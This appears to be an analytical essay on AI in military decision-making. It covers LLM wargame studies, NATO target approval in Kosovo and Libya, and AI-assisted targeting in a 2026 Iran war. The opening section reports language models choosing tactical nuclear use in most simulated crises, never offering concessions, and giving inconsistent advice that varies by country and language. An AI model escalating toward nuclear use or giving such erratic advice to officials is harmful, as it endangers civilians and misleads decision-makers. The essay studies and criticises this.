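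| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from simulated accidents, although the model had already chosen extreme nuclear options. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and did so in one game. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in 329 turns none chose any of the eight available concessions, even a minimal one.

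GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. If deadlines do have this effect, fast fighting could put leaders under time pressure and also make the AI advice they receive more aggressive.

Jensen and colleagues tested models with single questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the Chinese model ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23%. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers.

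GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between 64% and under 2%. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whether a model used a nuclear weapon at any point in a game. A 2% chance on each turn would add up to 33% over 20 turns. The rest may come from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent that also escalated, and every game ended with a winner. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

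The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same software the same question and give their minister opposite advice.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real doctrine. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where only the language varied. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is harder to justify than a difference between countries.

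Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their study doesn't show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military planning software, but they released the scenarios and answers for others to check. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game with AI players and argue that researchers still don't know why models escalate. Until they do, developers will have trouble predicting whether a change that makes a model escalate less in one game would also work in a real crisis.

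### Prediction and judgement

People who expect AI to speed up higher-level decisions think those decisions are slow mainly because of the way information is handled. In an article about its white paper, Scale AI calls commanders' manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck". The company wants commanders to set the aim and supervise the machine's reasoning. Lacey (2026) goes further in *Humanity's Last Order*, arguing that artificial general intelligence could make war move faster than humans can think and make a commander's statement of intent decisive.

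Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take the opposing view in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), arguing that higher-level decisions are slow because people disagree about aims and have little good data. They define prediction as filling in missing information, and judgement as determining what the possible outcomes are worth. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Full automation suits tasks that have both. Johnson makes a similar point and adds that information is poor in a crisis, when prediction and judgement are both difficult.

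A simplified choice about striking first, leaving law aside, shows the difference. Let *p* be the chance that a neighbour is about to attack, *W* the harm from waiting if it does, and *S* the harm from striking if it was not going to. Striking has the lower expected harm only if:

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *W*)

Software might estimate *p*, but *S* and *W* depend on what people value. If a minister thinks a surprise attack would be four times as bad as a needless war, she would strike when *p* is above 20%. If her colleague thinks a needless war would be twice as bad as a surprise attack, he would strike only when *p* is above 67%. At a forecast of 40%, they disagree, and receiving the forecast sooner won't change that. In the earlier example, where a warning meant a 16% chance of attack, both would wait, but both would strike if they mistook that chance for 95%.

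Better predictions can still end some arguments. The two ministers would agree if new intelligence moved the estimate to 5% or 90%. But it may be impossible to move the estimate that far if the neighbour's government has not yet decided what to do.

Evidence from planning staffs somewhat supports the view that information is the main problem. If collecting logistics data takes hundreds of hours, software should shorten campaign planning noticeably. The 36% result also supports this view, although its source makes it weaker evidence. The flawed plan at the Army War College partly fits too, because software with reliable data on resources might have avoided the mistake.

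The crisis simulations give more support to Goldfarb, Lindsay and Johnson. Nuclear escalation has no agreed right answer, and the models' answers varied with the run, the country and sometimes the language. Faster computing would produce those answers sooner but wouldn't show which one to follow. Students in the second Army War College game faced a similar difficulty, because they first had to recognize that Taiwan mattered.

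Faster analysis can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to count. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recalls how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to the enemy's determination. In a later study, only 2% of American commanders considered it an effective measure of success. Software could have added up those figures faster, but that would not have made them a better measure of progress.

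Richards and Arrington also think AI could make headquarters smaller, but Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, because people will have to maintain the data and settle new questions of judgement. Those people may need time to agree, even if each can work faster.

Most campaign plans involve both kinds of work. In the invented campaign for the strait, software could quickly calculate how many minesweepers and how much fuel each option needs. A commander, and probably a government, would still have to decide whether reopening the strait a month sooner was worth more deaths. None of these tests timed that choice separately. An exercise could do so by recording how long the staff takes to present its options and how long the commander or minister then takes to choose.

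## Political approval of targets in Kosovo and Libya

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo gives a rough measure of how long leaders take to choose when several governments share the decision. Operation Allied Force began on 24 March and lasted 78 days. NATO, which then had 19 members and made decisions unanimously, wanted the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to end the violence against Kosovo's ethnic Albanians and let refugees return. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) found that reviews by governments and senior headquarters often added two weeks to the time needed to approve a target.

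An approved target then entered the 72-hour air tasking cycle, so the whole process took about 17 days. Software that cut the tasking cycle to 28.8 hours, as in the earlier calculation, would have saved less than two days.

### From a target folder to a strike

Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes how a target reached the bombers:

1. Analysts at a US intelligence centre in England gathered satellite and drone images and other intelligence.
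2. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and US European Command in Germany put together a folder on each target. They judged its military value and the likely harm to civilians nearby.
3. Lawyers checked whether the target had military significance and whether an attack would comply with the Geneva Conventions.
4. A targeting board vetted the proposals and sent them to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who commanded the US task force.
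5. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, reviewed every target personally.
6. Staffs in Germany and on a command ship in the Mediterranean chose aim points and weapons.
7. The air operations center at Vicenza, in Italy, scheduled the strike.

Political leaders in Washington or at NATO could withhold approval for a target even after it had passed all the military reviews. Sometimes they withdrew approval so late that aircraft already on their way turned back.

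Accounts differ on how many governments examined individual targets. According to Lambeth, the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, approved the opening phases of the campaign, and most allies voted only on new categories of target. Britain, France and the United States could also review single targets that were politically important or close to civilians. But GAO lists the council among the bodies that often reviewed individual targets, and Lambeth reports that the Dutch government blocked an attack on one building. The rule was probably applied loosely, since a government that heard about a target could object to it, and a commander who needed that government's support had good reason to listen.

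Later in the campaign, the commanding general gained authority to approve mobile targets, and fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. GAO cites a count of 778 fixed targets that the general had approved, 495 of which (64%) also needed approval from higher authorities. More than 150 targets were still pending when the war ended. Even if higher authorities approved all 495, they averaged only about six a day, and at that rate they would have needed more than three weeks to clear the backlog.

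### Vetoes and postponements

NATO started with about 50 approved targets, most of them air defences. It planned to hit them within two days and expected Milosevic to give way. When he didn't, planners hurried to propose more. NATO's master list grew from 169 targets on the eve of the war to more than 976 by early June, although Lambeth warns that many of these were still unapproved candidates.

By the end of the first month, as many as 80% of strikes were repeat attacks on fixed targets. Lambeth mainly blames the shortage of approved targets, and quotes aircrews who complained of risking their lives "to turn bricks into powder". Some repeat attacks made sense, because the Serbs repaired damage quickly and large sites had many aim points.

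Lambeth records several refusals and delays:

| Target | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Milosevic's presidential palace | The Dutch government knew that it contained a Rembrandt | The Dutch steadfastly refused |
| Occupied army barracks | NATO ambassadors feared killing too many conscripts | The ambassadors refused approval |
| Milosevic's villa at Dobanovci | NATO's political leaders held back | Approval took more than a month |
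| State television | NATO's political leaders refused Clark permission | Cruise missiles hit it on 21 April, and broadcasts resumed 11 hours later |
| Belgrade's electricity supply | President Jacques Chirac of France opposed lasting damage | NATO used a weapon with temporary effects, then explosives three weeks later |

In the last case, the objection changed the weapon as well as the date. American planners and French officers looked for something Chirac would accept, and settled on bombs that scatter carbon threads over power lines and short-circuit them. On 3 May these bombs cut off electricity to 70% of the country. Workers restarted the equipment within 15 hours, and after a second attack they needed four. From 24 May, NATO attacked the grid for three nights running, severely damaging it and leaving 80% of Serbia without power.

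Governments became more willing to approve such targets after a NATO summit in Washington on 23–25 April, where leaders agreed that they could not accept defeat. For weeks, television had shown Serb forces driving people from their homes. The leaders had become willing to accept more force, a change that better intelligence on transformers would not have produced.

Besides politics, bad weather and missing information caused delays. Weather ruined more than half of the planned bombing sorties on 20 of the first 35 days. The documented delay from missing information was much shorter. When Clark wanted to close an airfield at Podgorica, planners had identified only half of the necessary aim points, and they needed 48 hours to find the rest and free enough aircraft.

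When Clark requested Apache attack helicopters, he needed permission to use a base rather than approval for targets. NATO agreed within four hours. Macedonia, his first choice, refused because refugees were overwhelming it. The US and Albanian governments took more than a week to approve a deployment to Albania, and the first battalion arrived 17 days after that. Washington was slower than NATO here, partly because the Pentagon's chiefs opposed the deployment.

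### The argument over committee approval

Many airmen thought NATO had wasted the shock of the opening attack. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air war, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War*, "I'd have gone for the head of the snake on the first night." He would have cut off Belgrade's electricity immediately.

Short's view follows US doctrine, which recommends attacking several kinds of vital target at once so that a government cannot repair one system while still using the others. Approving targets one at a time makes this difficult. An official told GAO that planners had proposed several targets at an oil refinery to stop production. They received approval for only some, so the strike did not fully disable the refinery. Some senior officials estimated that such restrictions had made the war two or three times longer.

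Those estimates came from interviews with American officers, and nobody can test them. They assume that Milosevic would have yielded sooner to a heavier attack. Lambeth accepts much of the airmen's complaint but doubts that anyone will ever know exactly why Milosevic gave in. Lambeth thinks the bombing mattered most, but Milosevic had also lost Russia's support and may have feared an invasion.

US officials and commanders shared responsibility with allied governments for the weak start. US officials predicted before the war that Milosevic would "quickly sue for peace". American commanders also disagreed about what to bomb. In his 2001 memoir, *Waging Modern War*, which Lambeth quotes, Clark calls success against Serb troops in Kosovo the "top priority" of the air effort. Short thought it wasteful to hunt for scattered, hidden troops without an army on the ground to force them into the open.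 Clark's attention to detail also took up commanders' time. He questioned individual aim points in video conferences, much as the generals Singer describes later did with drone video. Clark admits in the memoir that he often worked "further down into the details" than he would have liked.

Defenders of the process reply that the campaign could not have happened without the allies. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* concludes that alliance politics made the operation possible but also slowed it. The United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft, but it depended on allied bases and airspace. One member's coalition government included a party that threatened to resign if NATO sent ground troops. According to GAO, some senior US officials doubted that the bombing would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. American support was uncertain too. Five weeks into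 the war, a resolution to authorize the air campaign failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie.

Milosevic was trying to divide the alliance. He declared a ceasefire on 6 April, which NATO rejected. He could have won without shooting down any aircraft if enough governments had dropped out. NATO held together, and GAO says this was "perhaps" because the alliance departed from doctrine.

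The defenders of political approval make a persuasive case that allies needed to agree on the campaign and its limits, but a weaker one for sending 495 separate targets to higher authority. A government might have accepted clear rules on electricity, bridges and civilian casualties, then left commanders to apply them. But in March 1999 nobody wanted to admit that a long war was possible, so it was probably easier to agree on 50 targets than on rules for such a war.

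### The bombing of the Chinese embassy

Slow approval did not reliably catch mistakes. On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A news agency report in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000) says three people died, while Lambeth says four. The intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about a block away.

The CIA had the target agency's correct street address but matched it to the wrong building on satellite images. The embassy had moved into that building in 1996, but the planners' map did not show it there, even though cartographers had updated the map in 1997.

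*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 2015) sets out the US government's explanation to China. According to that explanation, none of the military or intelligence databases used to check targets held the correct location of the Chinese embassy, no later review caught the error, and nobody consulted anyone who might have recognized the building. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that the accident had been avoidable and blamed a failure in targeting procedures (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999).

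Intelligence officials said in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) that in other cases the reviews had often led them to drop targets or move aim points to reduce harm to the surroundings. But estimating what a bomb will do at a given spot doesn't reveal that planners have chosen the wrong spot.

Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same data. If five reviewers each have an 80% chance of noticing a wrong location and their checks are independent, an error will get past all five about once in 3,000 cases. If all five compare the target with the same outdated map, an error that the first reviewer misses will probably get past the others too. The shared AI models that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat criticize could create the same weakness.

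According to Lambeth, a CIA analyst raised questions that nobody resolved, and staff at European Command had concerns that they never passed to senior officers. Haste also contributed. Clark was pressing for 2,000 proposed targets, and the CIA division that suggested this one had no particular expertise in targeting or in Yugoslavia. Planners were therefore rushing to nominate targets that would then wait for approval.

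It is less certain that allied governments missed the error, because European Command assigned B-2 missions separately from NATO's own and most allies would not normally have reviewed them. The case is therefore stronger evidence about American checks than about the alliance's.

The mistake had immediate strategic effects. It caused a crisis between the United States and China, disrupted talks on ending the war, and led political leaders to halt the bombing of Belgrade for two weeks. NATO then required people with first-hand knowledge of a target to review it. On the first day after bombing resumed, aircraft accidentally damaged three ambassadors' residences, the Libyan embassy and a hospital, where four civilians died.

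### General limits and national refusals in Libya

NATO had 28 members when it went to war in Libya in 2011, and it controlled targets differently than it had in Kosovo. A United Nations resolution had authorized force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's troops. A US-led coalition began the bombing on 19 March, and NATO took command on 31 March.

*Precision and Purpose* (Mueller 2015), a collection of studies by RAND and outside experts, describes how NATO tried to avoid a repeat of Kosovo. All 28 members still formally made the decisions, but the eight carrying out strikes settled most questions among themselves beforehand. In the spring this group decided that commanders could attack Gaddafi's forces anywhere in Libya as long as attacks on civilians were continuing somewhere. Commanders could choose targets within that limit without asking the council about each one. France, which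 had insisted on reviewing targets in 1999, now wanted to avoid such reviews.

Individual countries kept control of their own aircraft through "red-card holders", officers with authority to refuse missions. Denmark's red-card holder, whose team included a legal adviser, sat in the operations room during every Danish mission and could cancel it if it went beyond the UN resolution or the Danish parliament's mandate. Under NATO command, red-card holders also joined the group that developed targets, so they could spot problems before anyone planned a strike.

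This arrangement was a form of pre-delegation. Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to take part shortly after midnight on 19 March, and Danish F-16s flew their first mission the next day. Because approval came quickly, the air force also got its preferred base, in Sicily, which was close enough to Libya for some flights to go without refuelling. During the war the Danes flew 600 missions and dropped 923 precision-guided bombs, without needing a new decision from Copenhagen on each target.

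A refusal also disrupted the campaign less in Libya than in Kosovo. When a Danish officer cancelled a mission, only Danish aircraft dropped out, and the commander could look for another country to carry it out. In 1999 some allies had also declined to attack targets that they let others hit, but an objection from the French or Dutch government could stop everyone from attacking a target. Norway refused more broadly by withdrawing its fighters at the start of August while the others fought on. It had agreed to send them for up to three months and had extended their stay a little.

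| | Kosovo, 1999 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 19 | 28 |
| Length of air war | 78 days | More than seven months |
| What governments approved | Phases, new categories and many single targets | General limits, mostly worked out by eight members |
| Effect of one country's refusal | Could protect a target from all allies | Withdrew that country's aircraft |
| Main shortage | Approved targets | Surveillance and targeting staff |

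The comparison makes the Libya process look somewhat better than it should, because the governments most likely to object stood aside. Germany had abstained in the UN vote and refused to take part, but chose not to block NATO. The allies also had a UN mandate and had ruled out sending an army. NATO members might have found it much harder to agree on general limits in 1999, when they were divided over the whole operation.

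Once target approval no longer set the pace, lack of information became a greater constraint. US officials told Mueller's contributors that the main limit on operations was a shortage of surveillance and of people skilled in developing targets. NATO needed about three weeks to get its air operations center working properly. It also replaced the coalition's 48-hour tasking cycle with its usual 72-hour one, which was too slow for the fighting on the ground, so crews had to find more of their targets after takeoff. Software like Maven could have helped far more in Libya than in Kosovo.

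Faster approval did not produce a short war. The rebels needed months to acquire weapons and experience. The allied governments had stopped arguing about most individual targets, but they still disagreed about what they were fighting for. Their leaders wanted Gaddafi gone, but the UN had authorized only the protection of civilians. Britain pressed to bomb more infrastructure, some of which belonged to companies from allied countries, while the United States preferred to wait for Gaddafi's forces to weaken.

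### Where AI could save time

Software could translate a target folder for several governments at once, so that none has to wait for its copy. It could also collect the evidence a lawyer needs, such as recent images and records of who uses a building, and identify what is missing. The lawyer would still have to decide whether the military gain justified the expected harm.

AI might also help clear secret material for release to allies. Maven's disclosure feature includes a library of policies that a language model can search, according to CSIS, which drew on unpublished Palantir documents. CSIS calls the existing process notoriously slow and expects that automating even parts of it could speed up sharing, but gives no measured result.

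The main disclosure problem in Kosovo was deliberate secrecy, which faster paperwork would not have solved. The Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of missions by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles because it feared leaks. Clark later said that at least one ally had passed targeting information to Yugoslavia. Because of the secrecy, American aircraft sometimes appeared without warning on NATO's radar displays. A faster disclosure tool that followed the Pentagon's rules would have withheld the same details.

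AI could help most clearly with estimates of civilian harm, because these changed decisions in 1999. Analysts could already predict how far a blast would reach and how far broken glass would fly with enough force to pierce skin. Lambeth reports that such calculations often persuaded civilian leaders to approve the most sensitive targets.

Suppose planners expect a strike to cause 25 civilian casualties. Under the later Kosovo rule, it would need approval from above, which might take two weeks. Software could test hundreds of combinations of weapon, aim point and angle, and find one with an estimate of 12. The commander could then approve the strike the same day, and fewer people would probably be hurt. But staff in a hurry would have a reason to keep adjusting the inputs until the estimate fell below the rule's threshold of 20, whether or not the real danger had changed. Somebody would have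 to compare the estimates with the results of earlier strikes.

Automated checks might also catch mistaken locations, but only with better data. A program that searched the military databases in 1999 would have found no embassy at the address and could have passed the target faster. To catch the error, it would have needed an outside source, such as a current list of diplomatic addresses.

Many of the Kosovo objections came from governments that already had the relevant information. The Dutch government knew about the Rembrandt, and NATO's ambassadors knew there were conscripts in the barracks. Software might have suggested the carbon-thread bombs to Chirac's critics sooner by listing weapons with temporary effects, but French and American officers would still have had to find out whether Chirac would accept them. The bigger time saving in Libya came from governments agreeing on limits in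 advance, which required them to accept responsibility for strikes they would not review.

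## The 2026 Iran war: rapid strikes and an unresolved conflict

Operation Epic Fury, the joint US-Israeli campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck about as many targets in Iran as NATO had listed after ten weeks of bombing in the Kosovo war. One of the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The campaign is the largest test so far of whether fast targeting produces results above the level of individual strikes. US forces used the Maven Smart System from the first day, and President Donald Trump predicted a war of four to five weeks. The fighting has since stopped and restarted several times. The Strait of Hormuz was open when the war began, but in December, more than nine months after the first attack, few oil tankers were using it. That month, the US commander's staff was trying to work out what the White House might accept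 as a victory.

### The first day and the weeks after it

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan, gives the two most quoted totals, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. A third total, from DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, helps show how the pace changed. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command announced on 11 March that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets.

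| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days, to 11 March | 4,500 | About 410 |
| Following 26 days | 7,500 | About 290 |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 |

All the totals are rounded minimums, so the averages are approximate. The date of the last total is also in doubt. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, puts the US total at 13,000 targets after one month. If that is right, US forces kept up a pace of just over 400 targets a day after 11 March instead of slowing down. With either date, they hit more than twice as many targets on the first day as on the average day that followed.

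That day is a poor measure of how fast a staff could produce targets, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Appleton (2026), in *Tehran at High Noon*, a commentary from the second day of the war, calls the operation "weeks in the making". This is a thin source, but the air tasking cycle also suggests advance preparation. If planners kept to the normal 72 hours, they had chosen most of the first day's targets before the war started. The United States had also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so its planners already had files on some targets. None of these accounts gives the number of first-day targets that were ready in advance.

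A staff that developed 300 targets a day for ten days before a war would start it with 3,000 targets. The number it struck on the first day would then depend on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Software might have shortened the preparation, but a count of first-day strikes would not show whether it did.

The average after the first of the 38 days, about 324 a day, is better evidence of what the force could sustain. But it doesn't isolate the speed of targeting, because shortages of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets could also have held the average down.

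CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say what it is comparing. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Yet the US-led coalition struck more than 150 targets in the first 24 hours of *Operation Desert Storm*, the 1991 air war against Iraq, according to *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an August 2026 Just Security essay by the law professor Michael Schmitt. The increase since 1991 is therefore less than sevenfold, and better aircraft and guided weapons must account for some of it. The CSIS figure may describe something narrower, such as the number of targets one staff could process.

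### Which processes took seconds

Cooper said in March that AI could cut hours or days of work to seconds, but the only process he named was sifting through large amounts of data. He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and he gave no figure for how long those decisions took.

In the May testimony, Stanley said that synchronizing targeting took hours instead of weeks, and also claimed that Maven and a related data platform had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". Both statements can be true only if they describe different work. If searching for a target takes seconds, but synchronizing takes hours and must happen before a strike, then synchronizing now limits how quickly strikes can happen.

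The clearest figure comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, The Washington Institute reports. That is at least 400 times faster. A crew flying towards a missile battery can act on such a warning immediately, without asking permission, so very little of the time saved is lost at later steps.

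In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) estimates from the totals that US forces hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, and calculates that people had just under three minutes to consider each one. But three minutes is the average interval between targets, which measures throughput rather than the time spent on each target. If ten teams worked in parallel around the clock, each could spend almost half an hour on a target and the force would still strike 500 a day. Arquilla may be right that reviews were rushed, but showing this would require records of how many people reviewed targets and for how long.

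### Fewer missiles, and a claim of objectives met

The argument that speed helped the campaign as a whole rests on what happened to Iran's forces. On 10 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% since the start of the operation and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. According to Cooper, Iran had fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days. US forces also took control of the air very quickly. Cooper later said they had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to "project power outside its borders".

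The tempo of the strikes probably contributed to the drop in attacks, because a launcher destroyed on the first day cannot fire on later days. If US forces had taken several weeks to hit the same launchers, Iran would probably have fired many more missiles at bases and cities. Fewer attacks mean fewer deaths, which is a benefit however the war ends.

The percentages are weaker evidence of how much Iran had lost, because launches also fall when crews hide or a government saves its missiles for a longer war. A daily count cannot distinguish these causes from actual losses. Events at the end of March suggest that Iran kept a useful reserve. One day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Iran's military "neutralized", Iranian missiles hit a base in Saudi Arabia, injuring 29 American soldiers and damaging refuelling and surveillance aircraft, according to Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of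 victory in Iran* (2026).

Cooper's claim is hard to test because almost any damage fits the word "degrade". The White House had used much stronger words. Schmitt's July essay in Just Security, *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, lists its four stated objectives as obliterating the missile arsenal, annihilating the navy, cutting off support for allied armed groups, and ensuring that Iran never gained a nuclear weapon. In July, Iran closed the strait and attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar, which shows that it has kept some ability to project power beyond its borders, even if its forces are much weaker than in February.

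The campaign probably achieved a large operational gain quickly, and officials probably overstated how complete it was. How much of the gain came from AI is unknown. The same air force with slower software would still have had stealth aircraft, guided weapons and the advantage of surprise.

### From April ceasefire to December stalemate

At first the US government seemed to want regime change in Iran, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. But within days Vice President JD Vance called regime change "incidental" to stopping a nuclear weapon, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio emphasized Iran's missiles and navy. The aims later grew to include reopening the strait, according to Schmitt, who recounts these shifts in Just Security. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom Schmitt considers at least as hardline as his father, had taken over within hours of the killing.

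Diplomacy moved far more slowly than targeting. Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal in March, and a ceasefire in April left the strait and the nuclear question unsettled. The two sides did not sign a memorandum of understanding until mid-June. In May, Reuters' Spetalnick (2026) wrote that "Trump may have won just about every battle," but asked whether the president was losing the war.

About three weeks after the signing, Iran began attacking merchant ships in the strait. The United States retaliated, Trump declared the ceasefire over, and both sides returned to sustained combat. US forces blockaded Iranian ports and bombed targets along the southern coast for about two weeks. On 14 July, Shuker and Milburn (2026) wrote in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), also from July,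 concluded that military pressure had neither brought down the regime nor made it capitulate.

Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, partly to allow talks through Oman, and announced another round on 2 August. At the end of August, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* reported no end in sight. In late November Iran was still attacking the American presence in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the strait. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the 3 November midterm elections.

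The latest accounts come from a CNN investigation of 7 December, summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US military struggles to define victory over Tehran*. Five US officials involved in military planning said that Iran was no closer to giving in and that American troops were worn out from preparing for new operations several times in recent weeks, only to be ordered to stand down. Trump was relying on economic pressure, which CIA Director John Ratcliffe called "strategic patience". US intelligence officials believed that Iran's leaders expected to outlast the United States, especially since Democrats had won control of Congress.

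Cooper's staff, meanwhile, was drawing up theories of what the White House would consider a victory and what the military would have to do to achieve it. Accounts differ on where the task came from. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Confused Over Trump’s Iran Strategy* (2026), which quotes CNN directly, and The Express Tribune's *Top US commander seeks to define victory in Iran war* (2026) report that Cooper gave it to his staff, whereas The Jerusalem Post reports that somebody gave it to Cooper. If Cooper acted alone, he was filling a gap left by the politicians, whereas an order from above would mean they were at least asking for options. One official said the staff had made several similar efforts in recent months.

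Central Command would not discuss its planning, so this account relies on anonymous officials, but it agrees with the public record. In the tenth month of the war, the commander did not know its aim, and software that analyses an image in seconds had not shortened the wait to find out.

### When the target list ran out

On 11 March, the day Cooper announced 5,500 targets, Trump told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces then struck about 7,500 more. Either Trump was exaggerating or planners kept adding to the list, and quite possibly both. Planners can always find something else to bomb in a country the size of Iran, so a target list runs out when they can no longer connect the next strike to a result that anyone wants.

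By July Cooper had reached that point in the fighting around the strait. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) relays an Axios report that Cooper recommended stopping the strikes. Two weeks of bombing had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and most of the designated targets were gone. Cooper saw no purpose in continuing without a decision to return to major combat and strike the 20% of Epic Fury's targets that remained. O'Connor writes more briefly that the list of targets "in Iran" was mostly exhausted, which makes the shortage sound more general than it was.

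Cooper gave this advice early in the week. Trump had been leaning towards a bigger campaign, but he began to change his mind on Thursday evening and decided against it on Friday, after officials had presented a strike plan for that day. Shortages of missiles to defend against Iranian attacks were another reason not to continue. The decision took the president a few days, which is normal for such a choice and quick compared with the months that went into the June memorandum.

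US forces around Hormuz ran short of targets because they had struck most of the list and their government had not decided what should follow. NATO had also run short in Kosovo, but because governments were slow to approve targets. Faster targeting makes a shortage like the one around Hormuz come sooner. A force that strikes 340 targets a day will get through a list of 3,400 in ten days, while one that strikes 34 a day will take more than three months. If the government needs two months to agree on its next aim, the slower force will still have planned targets to strike, but the faster one will have to wait, strike the same targets again or look for less useful ones.

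Schmitt thinks the campaign took the third course. Schmitt writes in Just Security that the early targets served identifiable purposes, but that the emphasis later moved to wearing down Iranian forces in general. Air Force doctrine warns planners against this drift and tells them to start with an objective, work out the effect that would achieve it, and only then choose the target.

Further attrition brought so little because Iran needs only a credible threat of attack to keep shipowners out of the strait. Suppose they refuse to sail when Iran seems able to hit more than one ship in 200, and that Iran can at first hit one in ten. If US strikes destroy 90% of that ability, Iran can still hit one ship in 100, which is twice the risk the owners will accept. The strait would stay closed even though the air force could truthfully report 90% success.

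### Did speed mislead the leaders?

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. Feldstein said targeting systems generate as many military targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes bring success. Officials counted the targets they had hit and paid too little attention to what they needed to achieve. The headline's claim that AI "betrayed" the war goes further than the interviews, in which former officials said the systems had mostly performed as programmed.

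Arquilla blames the Air Force's "obsession" with tempo more directly, and says it led to mistakes such as the first-day strike that killed about 150 people at a school in Minab. Schmitt, in a July essay in Just Security, calls Epic Fury "a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure" and mainly blames leaders who went to war without settling what it was for. The operation was designed around its opening attack, when American superiority was greatest, and was unprepared for the long struggle afterwards.

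Schmitt does give speed a role, however. In the August essay in Just Security, Schmitt accepts that the opening attack "clearly unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop", so Boyd's theory held for that attack. But no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the confusion, and the advantage soon faded. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, early strikes on the leadership opened the way for attacks on the Republican Guard, and coalition forces were ready to take advantage.

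Schmitt also describes how a fast opening can do harm. An attacker can bargain with a threat of future damage only until it carries out the threat. By killing Khamenei on the first night, the United States used up its strongest threat before negotiations began. The killing also convinced Iran's leaders that the regime's survival was at stake, which made them willing to bear much heavier losses.

The killing also bears on Lieutenant General Short's complaint about the opening of the Kosovo war. In Iran the attackers targeted the leadership at once, with many more strikes and no committee of allies to approve them, and the government survived. This weakens the claim that a heavier first blow would have settled the Kosovo war, but one case cannot refute Short, since Milosevic's Yugoslavia had fewer ways to hit back than Iran.

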